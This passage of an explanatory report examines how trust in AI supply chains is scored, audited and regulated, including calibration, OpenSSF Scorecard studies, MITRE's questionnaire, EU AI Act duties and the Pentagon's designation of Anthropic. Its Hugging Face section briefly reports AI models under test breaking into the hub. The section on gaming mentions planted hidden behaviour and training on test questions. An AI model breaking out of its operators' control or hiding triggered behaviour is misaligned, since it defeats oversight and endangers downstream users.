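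Hopkins and colleagues formalize this idea by assuming that the maker of a component knows about everything within m steps upstream and every link between those components. Any interaction further away is hidden. With m = 1, the software firm knows that the assistant contains the tuned model but not which base model or conversations went into it. This definition can overstate what a company knows, because a company may know two of its suppliers well without knowing that one depends on the other, as when the annotation company secretly drafts its conversations with the laboratory's model.

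Hopkins and colleagues describe a danger of overconfidence on data that reached a model by two routes. If the tuning firm finds that the base model already agrees with most of the new conversations, it may take this as confirmation that both are right, but the agreement confirms nothing if the model wrote the conversations. This is double counting again, but here nothing in the evidence shows that it has a common source.

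*Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives before a user's question. Each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions but can see only those it wrote. The software firm might tell the model never to discuss a customer's health, while the insurer tells it to state every exclusion. Each instruction is sensible on its own, but neither company would know that they conflict.

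Some suppliers withhold information for commercial reasons, and others don't realise they have created a risk. Outsiders can recover part of the missing information from public documents. Cen and colleagues searched for such documents about 36 large model providers and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents, producing a map of 4,520 organisations. They checked 50 relationships by hand and found 45 correct in every detail they examined. They couldn't check the source for four others, and the last was an established relationship wrongly described as only proposed.

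The relationships on the map are mostly real, but the check doesn't show how many are missing. The map can't include deals that no public document mentions. It is also most complete for companies close to the large model providers, and about 80% of its relationships appeared in only one document in a given month. A small annotation company that signs confidential contracts would probably be absent.

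Trust scores can't easily account for such gaps. The insurer can record an uncertainty of 1 for an annotation company it knows about but has no evidence on. If it doesn't know the company exists, it records nothing, and its score for the assistant looks more certain than it should. The insurer can at least ask each supplier to state in writing how far upstream its knowledge goes. An answer of "one step" is useful because it shows where the insurer's uncertainty should begin.

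### Hugging Face in 2026

Even a complete map of the chain would soon be out of date. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, according to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected. In September, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, as The Next Web reported in *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026).

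The two events gave people reasons to reconsider different things. Suppose the tuning firm had downloaded its base model from Hugging Face:

| Trustor, trustee and activity | After the break-in | After news of the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning firm trusts the hub to deliver files unaltered | Less, unless the firm checks the laboratory's signature itself | Little changed |
| Laboratory trusts the hub to protect its account | Less, until it knows what the hub has repaired | Depends on Nvidia's plans for security |
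| A rival chip maker trusts the hub to treat its software fairly | Little changed | Less, because its competitor will own the hub |
| Insurer trusts the assistant to state exclusions | Unchanged, if the tuning firm's file still matches the signed one | Unchanged |

The first row shows the practical value of a signature. A tuning firm that had checked the laboratory's signature could hash its copy again and confirm in minutes that it had the right file, while a firm that had relied on the hub would have to wait for the hub to report what had happened.

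On Cen and colleagues' map, Hugging Face had 254 ties and 1,453 organisations within two steps downstream, while Nvidia had 1,163 ties and 1,817 organisations. These figures include partnerships and investments. If we count only the supply of goods, services or access, Hugging Face had 942 organisations within two steps downstream. If each of them relied on Hugging Face for just three activities, the break-in would have required reviewing 2,826 trust relations, not counting the many individual users, who are not mapped. The break-in also gave people a reason to reconsider how far they trusted OpenAI to control the models it was testing.

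The sale also affects independence. A buyer might have relied on the hub to store a model safely and on Nvidia's hardware to show which program was running. Two unrelated companies provided those checks, but both checks will have the same owner once the sale is complete. Together they could then protect the buyer less, even if both scores stay the same.

A score that falls by a fixed proportion each day would have missed both events. Scores need to change when such events happen, which is possible only if someone has recorded what each score depends on. Even then, a buyer may not be able to act on the new score quickly. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that an application built around one model's peculiarities can be costly to move to another supplier. The insurer might rely for months on a company it no longer trusts.

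The insurer can store each score with a list of the suppliers, files and tests it is based on. After a break-in at the hub, it could then search for the hub's name to find which scores to recalculate first.

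## How would one know that a trust score is right?

A trust score of 0.9 for the assistant could be wrong even if the insurer updates it after every break-in, takeover and new release, because it may have been wrong from the start. To check the score, the insurer needs a definition of what it measures, a scale on which the arithmetic makes sense, results that stay the same when nothing has changed, and evidence that high scorers behave better than low scorers.

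### Measuring what nobody can see

Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from things they can observe, much as they infer a teacher's quality from test results. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) judge measurements of such qualities by their reliability and construct validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result, and valid if it captures the quality it is meant to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

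Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven components. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a paper on bias in ranking algorithms, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, summarise most of them. For a trust score, they come to these questions:

| Component | Question |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the method look plausible? |
| Content validity | Does it cover every relevant part of trustworthiness? |
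| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it also pick up something else, such as fame? |
| Predictive validity | Does it go with outcomes that trustworthiness should affect? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it fit what people already have good reason to believe? |
| Consequential validity | What happens once people start using it? |

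A score can pass some of these tests and fail others. SkillFortify's formula looks plausible because signatures and clean records are good signs. But it does badly on hypothesis validity, because it can rank a skill that steals passwords above a harmless one. Agreement between two scores can also mislead, since both may reward popularity. A buyer can check for this by testing whether a score still separates good suppliers from bad ones when they are similar in size and fame.

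In *Can we measure trust?*, a presentation from France's national metrology (measurement science) laboratory, Delaborde (2022) raises the more basic objection that many aspects of trust are "not measurable in themselves" because they are subjective or vague. Accuracy and reliability have established measures, but safety, auditability and absence of bias are not yet fully defined. Delaborde recommends assessing trustworthiness instead, one attribute at a time, with a suitable method and acceptable range for each.

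The objection is right about a single figure for trust in general, but it is weaker against a narrow claim. The insurer can count how often the October version correctly answers customers' questions about exclusions, and so estimate a clearly defined share. "The trustworthiness of the software firm" has no definition until someone says what the firm is supposed to do. Delaborde doesn't reject totals altogether, since the presentation's next steps include an overall trustworthiness score. Producing that score would still require combining the attributes, and the type of scale affects how that can be done.

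### The trouble with averaging levels

SkillFortify's levels are ordinal, meaning that they rank skills without showing how far apart they are. A skill at L2 ranks above one at L1, but nothing shows that the step from L0 to L1 is as large as the step from L2 to L3. Averaging the levels treats all the steps as equal.

Suppose two suppliers each publish three skills. Averaging the skills' levels requires replacing each level with a number. The table shows two sets of numbers that both preserve the order of the levels.

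| Supplier | Levels | Average using 0, 1, 2, 3 | Average using 0, 5, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | L0, L2, L3 | 1.67 | 4.33 |
| Y | L1, L1, L2 | 1.33 | 5.33 |

X has the higher average with one set of numbers and Y with the other, although neither supplier's skills have changed, so the averages depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The median puts X ahead whatever numbers stand for the levels, because X's middle skill is at L2 and Y's is at L1. The minimum doesn't depend on the numbers either, but it puts Y ahead. The median describes a supplier's typical skill and the minimum describes its worst, and a buyer can decide which matters more.

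Researchers often average ordinal answers anyway, including answers to questionnaires like the one on which the claims manager scored 5.2. This is tolerable if the ranking stays the same under every reasonable way of assigning numbers to the answers, but someone has to check that it does.

Scorecard's marks from 0 to 10 are also unevenly spaced, even though they look more like amounts. Its check for known vulnerabilities gives 10 to a project with none, 9 to a project with one, and 0 to a project with ten or more. Zahan and Williams (2025) collected npm data for *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, an earlier version of *Assumptions to Evidence*. One project in that data had 637 known vulnerabilities and would get the same mark as a project with ten.

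Maintenance scores are clustered even more tightly. A project gets the top score if it has at least one commit (a recorded change to its code) every week for 90 days. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 75.9% of packages on PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, scored 0. A package can score 0 because it was abandoned or because it is finished and needs no changes.

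### Calibration and the Brier score

A probability is a better scale for a trust score because anyone can check it against outcomes. A score is calibrated if about 90% of the components that score 0.9 prove sound, and the same holds for every other score. If 100 components score 0.9 and only 80 prove sound, the score is overconfident.

If each of 100 components had a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, 80 or fewer would prove sound only about once in 500 such trials, so bad luck would be an unlikely explanation for a result that low. With ten components, eight or fewer would prove sound about a quarter of the time, so a sample that small reveals little about whether the score is right. A hundred models made from one base model may be little better than a small sample, because they can all fail together.

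Calibration isn't enough for choosing a supplier. If 80% of all components are sound, a score of 0.8 for every component is perfectly calibrated and doesn't help anyone choose between them. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

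Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of components, fᵢ is the trust score of component i, and oᵢ is 1 if the component proves sound and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 0.5 gets 0.25. The table compares three ways of scoring the same 100 components, of which 80 are sound.

| Trust scores | Number that prove sound | Calibrated? | Brier score |
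|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for all 100 | 80 | No | 0.17 |
| 0.8 for all 100 | 80 | Yes | 0.16 |
| 0.98 for 50 and 0.62 for the rest | 49 and 31 | Yes | 0.13 |

If each component in a group is sound with probability p and all of them get the score f, their expected Brier score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term penalizes poor calibration and is 0 only when f equals p, so a forecaster does best by reporting an honest estimate. The second term remains until someone finds a way to tell the components in the group apart, as in the table's last row.

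SkillFortify's scores aren't probabilities, but anyone with enough data on which skills proved sound could convert them. If 930 of 1,000 skills that scored between 0.75 and 0.8 proved sound, a new skill in that band would have about a 93% chance of being sound. An underwriter could do the same with suppliers' grades, given a record of which suppliers later caused losses.

### Scarce outcomes and rare faults

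That record hardly exists, because many faults stay hidden and many known faults never reach a public database. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* cites researchers who used five methods to search OpenMRS, a medical records system, and found 1,047 vulnerabilities, while the public list at the time had 11. Faults in models probably go unrecorded even more often, because customers who believe a model's bad advice don't complain.

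Good suppliers also fail so rarely that buyers learn about their reliability slowly. If the assistant handles 3,000 separate conversations without leaking a medical record, the insurer can be about 95% confident that it leaks records in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. If the software firm then replaces the model, the insurer has to start counting again.

Rare faults also make alarms hard to interpret. Suppose one component in 1,000 is malicious, and a check catches 90% of malicious components but wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. Among 100,000 components, 100 are malicious and the check catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 sound ones. So only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are correct.

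The check is still useful. Reviewers can examine 1,089 components instead of 100,000, and the chance that an unflagged component is malicious falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. But a buyer who treated every flag as proof of malice would reject eleven honest suppliers for each malicious one.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on the base rate, here the share of components that are malicious. Bhardwaj cites a scan of 98,380 agent skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, about 1 in 630. On that collection, about 13% of the same check's alarms would be correct. On ClawHub, where Koi judged about one skill in eight malicious, about 92% would have been correct. A buyer therefore needs to know the base rate as well as the accuracy a seller quotes for the check.

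A Brier score can also be misleadingly good when faults are rare. If one component in 1,000 is malicious, a program that gives every component a trust score of 0.999 gets a Brier score of about 0.001 without identifying any malicious components. Any new trust score should therefore have to beat a program that always answers with the base rate.

### Does Scorecard predict vulnerabilities?

Scorecard has had more predictive testing than most trust scores, and two studies by overlapping teams reached opposite results. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* compared the Scorecard totals of 2,422 npm and PyPI packages with the number of vulnerabilities reported in each. Packages with higher totals had more reported vulnerabilities, about half a vulnerability for each extra point, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the practices prevent them. The total explained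 only 4% of the variation in vulnerability counts, and models that used the separate practices explained at most 12%.

Popularity may account for the result. The packages averaged 72 million downloads a year, and a package with more users has more people looking for its flaws. The sample also included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, so the researchers couldn't test whether packages with high scores are more likely to have none. And they measured practices at one moment but counted vulnerabilities over each package's whole life, so some projects may have improved their practices in response to earlier vulnerabilities.

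Zahan and Williams tried again with 146,951 npm packages. They counted only open vulnerabilities, including those in each project's dependencies, and controlled for the project's age, size, contributors, downloads and number of dependencies. Projects with higher total scores had fewer vulnerabilities. They also paired projects above the median total score with similar projects below it, and estimated that the higher-scoring projects had 1.9 fewer vulnerabilities. The average across all projects was 16.4 vulnerabilities.

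Their other main figure is harder to interpret. They report a coefficient of −1.4 and take it to mean 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra point. But they describe a model that works with the logarithm of the expected count. In such a model, each extra point would multiply the expected count by e^(−1.4), or about a quarter, which would be a far larger effect.

The test is also partly circular, because Zahan and Williams took their vulnerability counts from Scorecard's own check or from the same underlying data, and that check contributes to the total. Ten of the checks gave a result for nearly every project, and their weights add up to 57.5. For a project scored on only those ten, going from no vulnerabilities to ten would by itself lower the total by 10 × 7.5/57.5, or 1.3 points. That is a large drop when 90% of the projects score 3.6 or less. Some of the association between low totals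 and vulnerabilities therefore comes from the formula, and a fair test would remove the vulnerability check from the total.

Other outcomes gave mixed results. In the simple regression, projects with higher scores replaced vulnerable dependencies sooner, but in the paired comparison they took about 75 days longer. Projects that reviewed their code had more known vulnerabilities, which Zahan and Williams suggest is because review finds them. They may well be right, but if careful review can raise the count while careful programming lowers it, the count can't show whether the score works. A better measure would be the number of successful attacks, or the number of flaws that independent testers find in a fixed number of hours.

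Neither study made a forecast in the ordinary sense. To make one, a researcher would record today's scores, wait two years, and count the serious flaws found in that time. She would then check whether the scores predicted those flaws better than each project's age and popularity alone. On the present evidence, Scorecard is a reasonable list of good practices, but nobody can yet say how much a score two points higher reduces a buyer's risk.

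### What SkillFortify's evaluation tested

Bhardwaj proves that favourable evidence never lowers a trust score, a property called monotonicity. This follows directly from the formula, because a weighted sum with no negative weights can't fall when one of its inputs rises. The theorem would hold even if the inputs had nothing to do with safety, so it shows that the formula is consistent but gives no evidence about whether skills with high scores are safe.

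The experiment on trust scores had the same limit. Bhardwaj constructed ten scenarios, followed each for 20 steps, and confirmed that no score fell when the evidence was favourable. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this checks that the program matches the mathematics. The evaluation did not compare trust scores with what skills later did. Several of the signals depend on records that marketplaces don't yet keep, so the current program mainly uses information from the skill itself.

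The paper's best-known figure is the F1 score of 96.15% that SkillFortify's code scanner achieved in a test on generated skills. F1 combines the share of malicious skills that the scanner catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The scanner missed 20 of the 270 malicious skills. It found all the skills that opened a secret connection for an attacker, but only four of the eight that imitated another skill's name and none of the eight that tried to pass for a company's internal component. A scanner can't detect those last two tricks without a list of the genuine names.

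Because half of the test skills were malicious, the result doesn't show how well the scanner would do in a real marketplace. Suppose it scanned the 98,380 skills, 157 of them malicious, and caught the same share of malicious skills as in the test. If its false-alarm rate were really 0, every alarm would be correct. If the rate were 1.4%, the upper end of the test's margin of error, the scanner would raise about 1,375 false alarms and 145 correct ones, so fewer than 10% of its alarms would be correct.

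### Popularity and ancestry as predictors

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* offers a test of another common signal, popularity. It followed 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged, for example because loading the file could run hidden code. Developers had referred to 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in 5,040 public code repositories. One flagged model, a sentiment classifier, had more than 655,000 downloads, so a trust score that rewarded downloads would rate it highly.

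The study gives no comparable figure for unflagged models, so it doesn't show that warnings have no effect. Some of the use is harmless, since the flagged model with the most references is one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. A scanner's flag is also another measurement rather than an outcome, so a trust score's agreement with it would be evidence only of convergent validity.

A model's ancestry looks more promising as a signal. The scanner had also flagged 43 of the 419 models fine-tuned from the flagged ones, or about 10%, compared with roughly 1% of the about 1.4 million repositories in its database in 2025. The comparison is rough, and the rate may be higher mainly because fine-tuned models inherit their parent's risky file format. Still, it suggests that a buyer can learn something about a model from its parents.

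### Scores straight from a language model

A buyer might ask a language model for a trust score instead of using a formula. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Trustworthiness Assessment of Web Applications* (Yarotskyi, D'Abruzzo Pereira and Campos, 2026) tested this with five models from OpenAI and Google, none newer than 2025. The researchers asked the models whether each of 42 Java functions followed 16 recommended practices for checking users' input. With no extra guidance, the best model, GPT-4.1, was 95% accurate against experts' labels, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was 55% accurate.

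The models did much worse when asked for a single trust score between 0 and 1, even though the question included the practice-by-practice results. Their scores differed from the reference scores by 0.40 to 0.60 on average. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.5, so at least one model did worse than that fixed answer would have. The scores also varied widely between equivalent inputs.

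Yarotskyi and colleagues got better results when a language model answered the yes-or-no questions and a fixed formula combined the answers. In most of their set-ups, the scores separated secure versions of the functions from vulnerable ones. This approach seems sensible, and newer models may answer the questions more accurately.

The reference scores, though, came from applying the same formula to the experts' labels, so a small error would show only that a model agreed with the formula. As printed, the formula takes the reciprocal of Σ wᵢ/rᵢ, where wᵢ is a practice's weight and rᵢ is 1 if the function follows the practice and 0 if it doesn't. The score would therefore be 0 if any practice were missing and 1 otherwise. The study reports scores in between, so its program must have handled missing practices in some other way.

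### When suppliers game the score

A score that predicts failures today may stop doing so once suppliers' income depends on it. This is often called Goodhart's law. Frequent commits are a sign of care as long as people make them because the code needs work. If customers require a high maintenance score, an author can earn it with 13 trivial commits in 90 days. A tuning firm could also train its model on the published test questions, and the model would then do better on the test than with real customers.

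Attackers can also fake the evidence. In 2022 the security firm Checkmarx warned that attackers could alter commit records to make a code repository look older, or to make respected developers appear to have contributed. They can also buy fake users and reviews. A new, anonymous and malicious skill scores 0.2 in SkillFortify's formula. If its author bought enough fake users and reviews to get full marks for community, the score would rise to 0.4, which would lift the skill from L0 to L1, the level called "signed", even though nobody had signed it. Bhardwaj values the monotonicity theorem because it means that improvement never lowers a score, but convincing fake evidence of improvement can raise the score too.

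Fake identities are a particular danger for scores that come from ratings. In 2005 Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation system can stop a party from gaining by creating fake identities, unless the system is trivial, for instance because it gives everyone the same score. A system is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the parties are.

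The proof starts with a careless tuning firm that creates a fake copy of every company in the network and of every rating between them. The fake network has the same pattern of ratings as the real one, so a symmetric system must give each fake company the same score as its original. The careless firm therefore owns a company that ties for first place. Better statistics can't solve this, because nothing in the pattern of ratings distinguishes the real half from the fake half.

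The theorem does not apply to a system that treats some parties differently. The insurer could start from companies it already knows and count other ratings only if a chain of ratings connects them to those companies. The fake network would then get no credit unless a real company vouched for part of it. Cheng and Friedman showed that some systems of this kind do resist fake identities. The drawbacks are that a good new supplier with no connections also gets no credit, and that different buyers get different rankings. The different rankings are tolerable, since buyers often have good reasons to trust the same supplier to different degrees. This defence also does not stop a well-connected company from accepting bribes for its ratings.

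A marketplace can make fake identities harder to create by checking documents or charging a deposit. A deposit of £500 would cost someone with 1,000 fake accounts £500,000, but it would also drive away students and hobbyists who publish useful work for free. Document checks remove authors' anonymity, and they don't help when a thief takes over a real author's account.

Secret test questions make it harder to train a model for the test, but buyers can't judge whether the questions suit their customers, or whether two auditors used the same ones. An auditor could publish a hash of each question in advance and release the questions after the test, though it would have to write new ones for each test. Even secret tests can't rule out hidden behaviour that someone upstream planted in a model, because it may appear only in conditions that no tester tries.

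Random audits are a more general defence, because a supplier can't prepare only for the items on a checklist. Cheating that would gain a supplier G is unprofitable if q × F is greater than G, where q is the probability that an audit catches it and F is the penalty. If a better score would bring the tuning firm £10,000 of extra business and the marketplace thoroughly audits 5% of suppliers, the penalty would have to exceed £200,000. Auditing half of the suppliers would reduce this to £20,000 but require ten times as many audits. An anonymous author can abandon the account when caught, so a fine works only if the marketplace already holds the money.

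## How do regulators and buyers judge suppliers?

Buyers have to choose suppliers now, although nobody has shown that a trust score reliably predicts failures. Buyers and regulators use several methods, only some of which involve measurement. Buyers send out questionnaires, rely on documents that suppliers must produce by law, and accept auditors' certificates. Governments can also ban a supplier.

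### What organisations know about their suppliers

Many organisations can't see much of the chain they depend on. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by Plexal, a British company that runs innovation programmes, and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre, includes a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations in fields such as banking, defence and cyber security. Of these people, 78% reported limited or partial visibility of their organisation's AI supply chain, and 28% reported a change of vendor because of trust or compliance problems.

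These percentages match 14 and 5 of the 18 respondents. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share that had changed vendors could be anywhere from about 10% to 53%. This sample wasn't random. It included people from Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and the Oxford centre itself, which probably know more about their suppliers than most buyers do, so poor visibility may be even more common elsewhere. The second figure also combines two reasons for leaving, since a buyer might trust a vendor and still drop it for lacking a required certificate.

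The survey informed a workshop where participants discussed what made AI suppliers hard to assess. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre list difficulties including secrecy about suppliers' security practices, unclear accountability, and a lack of metrics and standards for judging a service. They recommend testing components before use, writing security requirements into contracts, and monitoring models after deployment, but they do not report how many organisations already do this.

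### MITRE's System of Trust

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works mainly for the US government, has built the most detailed general questionnaire for judging suppliers. Martin (2020), in *The Supply Chain Security System of Trust*, explains that MITRE wanted yes-or-no questions that people without specialist training could answer. He compares them with blood pressure readings, where interpreting the two raw numbers takes training but anyone can say whether both are below a stated limit.

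MITRE's *System of Trust Body of Knowledge* (2025) has 15 main categories of risk:

| Type of risk | Categories |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Financial stability, organisational security, susceptibility to attack, quality culture, organisational effectiveness, ethics, external influences |
| Supply (the product) | Malicious tampering, counterfeiting, hygiene (whether the product performs as expected), availability |
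| Service | Quality, resilience, security, integrity |

Below these are 701 specific risks and 1,363 questions for detecting them. For example, to judge whether a supplier lacks experience, an assessor asks whether it is less than three years old, between three and ten, or older. The cut-offs make the answers consistent, but a company just over three years old isn't much safer than one just under.

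No buyer is meant to ask everything. The insurer could assess the software firm like this:

1. It selects the risks that matter for this purchase, which MITRE calls a profile. It might drop the questions about factories and packaging and keep 40 risks.
2. It gives each risk a weight, and decides which would rule the firm out. Leaking medical records might be one.
3. It collects evidence from public filings, the firm's own answers, certificates and tests of the assistant.
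4. It scores each risk and marks those it couldn't assess.
5. It plots the categories on a radar chart, which has one spoke for each category, and writes down the evidence behind each score.

The fourth step deals with missing evidence better than many trust scores do. According to MITRE's *SoT Assessment*, the tool shows how many risks the buyer has assessed and the lowest and highest final scores still possible. Suppose the insurer weights its 40 risks equally and finds 10 of them present at the software firm, a risk score of 25%. At a rival firm, it can assess only 30 of the 40 and finds 6 present. The rival looks safer, at 20% of the risks assessed, but its final score could be anything from 15% to 40%, so the insurer can't yet rank the two firms.

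MITRE's *System of Trust Framework* describes its method as working towards "a probabilistic risk assessment", but MITRE acknowledges a general lack of historical statistics on supply-chain security. Without those statistics, the method's scores are an index, like SkillFortify's, and don't give the chance of a loss.

MITRE also warns that its main risk areas "do not easily or usefully combine", because a supplier's healthy finances don't make up for tainted goods. MITRE's *Scoring Risk* says that a way to stop low-risk answers from diluting serious findings is still being developed, so the insurer should apply its own vetoes first.

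There is little evidence that the scores work. In a pilot in late 2020, MITRE scored 11 companies on 52 questions, and Company 10 had a clearly larger risk profile than the others. MITRE presents the pilot as a proof of concept, not as a test of whether Company 10 later caused more trouble. Martin himself wrote that many of the factors in building trust can't be quantified.

### What European law makes suppliers pass on

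A questionnaire is useful only if the supplier answers it well, and a supplier can refuse to answer. The European Union's AI Act gives some companies a right to information from their suppliers. Most of its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the heaviest apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that price life or health insurance for individuals, but probably not an assistant that explains insurance cover.

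If the insurer adapts the assistant to price health insurance, Article 25 makes the insurer the provider of a high-risk system. The insurer then has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, although it built almost none of the system. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, specifies that the software firm must in that case supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the insurer access for testing where relevant.

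The software firm can avoid all this by clearly specifying that its assistant must not be changed into a high-risk system. An insurer that plans such a change should therefore read the terms before buying.

Under a second rule, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify what information and technical access the provider will get. People who publish free, open-source tools or components, such as a data-cleaning program, are exempt. The European Union did not extend this exemption to general-purpose AI models, so a laboratory must still comply if it releases its base model under an open licence.

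These duties aren't yet binding. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the pricing tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Since 2 August 2025, a separate duty in Article 53 of the Act has required makers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them, with an exception for some open-source models.

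Governments have also tried to agree on what such documentation should contain. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and its Italian counterpart led work on AI bills of materials for the G7. The G7 published an outline, BSI's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and then a list of minimum contents. The list, from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), distinguishes the author of a bill of materials from the producer of the component it describes. The distinction matters when a tuning firm has to describe a base model that it didn't make. If the producer gives no version number, the author should record the version as unknown so that buyers can see the gap.

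The G7 list is voluntary, but Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) suggests that following it could help companies meet some of their duties under the AI Act.

Few of these rules require anyone to measure how well a system works:

| Rule | Date | Disclosure or measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose models give documentation to companies that build on them | Since August 2025 | Mainly disclosure |
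| Providers of high-risk systems test them and declare their accuracy | December 2027 or August 2028 | Measurement |
| The original provider helps a company that turns its system into a high-risk one | December 2027 or August 2028 | Disclosure, with access for testing |
| Providers and their suppliers agree in writing what to share | December 2027 or August 2028 | Disclosure |
| Companies publish AI bills of materials with the G7's minimum contents | Voluntary | Mainly disclosure |

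Disclosure still makes measurement easier. If the software firm admits that the assistant often misreads policies with several riders, the insurer knows which questions to test first. But a supplier can fully meet a disclosure duty by honestly describing a bad product.

A weakness of the measurement duty is that the Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for insurance pricing, assess their own compliance without an outside body. A buyer who wants an independent assessment has to find an auditor.

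### Who vouches for the auditor?

Audits are paid judgements about trustworthiness, and two US state measures from 2026 concern the market for them. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which would increase demand. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, which would help buyers find out who sells audits.

What an audit is worth depends on how often bad products pass. Suppose 80% of models are sound and an auditor passes 95% of the sound ones. The table shows how likely a model is to be sound once it has passed:

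| Share of faulty models the auditor passes | Chance that a model with a pass is sound |
|---|---|
| 10% | 97% |
| 50% | 88% |
| 95% | 80% |

In the last row, the auditor passes faulty models as readily as sound ones, so its certificate adds nothing to the 80% the buyer already knew. Yet the certificates from all three auditors could look the same. If suppliers choose and pay their auditors, the most lenient one may also get the most business.

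European lawmakers have partly separated paying an assessor from choosing one. Certain high-risk systems need an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved. Under the European Union's amendments, the Commission is responsible for arranging these assessments when its AI Office supervises the system. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, and can withdraw the work at once if the body does it badly. The provider still pays the body directly, but the body has less incentive to please the provider, since a strict body can keep its work as long as the Commission is satisfied.

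But someone then has to judge whether the Commission and the national authorities choose well. The same question comes up in private purchasing. MITRE's *SoT Body of Knowledge* treats a trusted third party's certification of a supplier's security practices as an answer to the relevant questions. The risk score then depends partly on the insurer's trust in the certifier, which the score doesn't show.

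Comparing auditors' verdicts with what happened later would show which auditors are reliable. Another layer of approval wouldn't, because someone would have to vouch for that layer too. A registry could record every verdict, whether the model passed or failed, and add any serious fault found in the next two years. Buyers could then see, for example, that one auditor's approved models had serious faults three times as often as another's. The comparison would have to allow for differences in the models, since an auditor who takes on difficult cases would otherwise look careless.

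### When a government excludes a supplier

A government can reject a supplier without scoring it. Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that 10 U.S.C. § 3252 permits the US Defense Department to keep designated systems out of its purchases. 41 U.S.C. § 4713 gives similar powers to federal agencies more widely. Both statutes define supply-chain risk mainly in terms of sabotage and hidden manipulation, and neither requires officials to calculate a probability.

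In 2026 the department used both powers against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, lists the two designations and the separate cases about them (Anthropic, 2026). CGTN (2026) reports that no US company had publicly received such a designation before.

The dispute began over how the military could use Claude. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

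The government holds that a supplier has no right to restrict military operations. CGTN quotes Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche as saying that authority over them belongs to the president and the department, not to a technology company. A practical reason for this position is that a commander who relies on a model needs to know its maker won't forbid a lawful use at a critical moment.

Anthropic argues that the government is punishing it for disagreeing. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the company believes the case affects every federal contractor whose views the government dislikes. A&O Shearman's *DOW and Anthropic showdown continues* lists the company's legal claims, including violations of free speech and due process. Anthropic also claims that officials exceeded their legal powers.

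The courts have so far reached different results on the two designations:

- On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation under § 3252.
- On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under § 4713 while that case continued. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a conflict.
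- In August, a judge again ruled for Anthropic. Axios reported that the government was expected to appeal and that the D.C. Circuit case was still pending.

After a court ruling, senior Pentagon official Emil Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

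The two sides broadly agree about what Anthropic would do, so more measurement would not have settled this dispute. They disagree about what Anthropic should be trusted to do. The department can be almost certain that Anthropic won't supply a model for every lawful purpose. That refusal makes Anthropic unreliable if it is being trusted to supply one, but it is evidence of reliability if Anthropic is being trusted to keep to limits it has stated openly. The main public arguments on both sides have little to do with how often Claude makes mistakes.

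The designation therefore tells the insurer almost nothing about whether an assistant built on Claude would state exclusions correctly. It may affect whether the insurer can use the assistant for a particular customer, since MeriTalk reports that contractors can't use Anthropic's models on defence contracts while the designation is in force.

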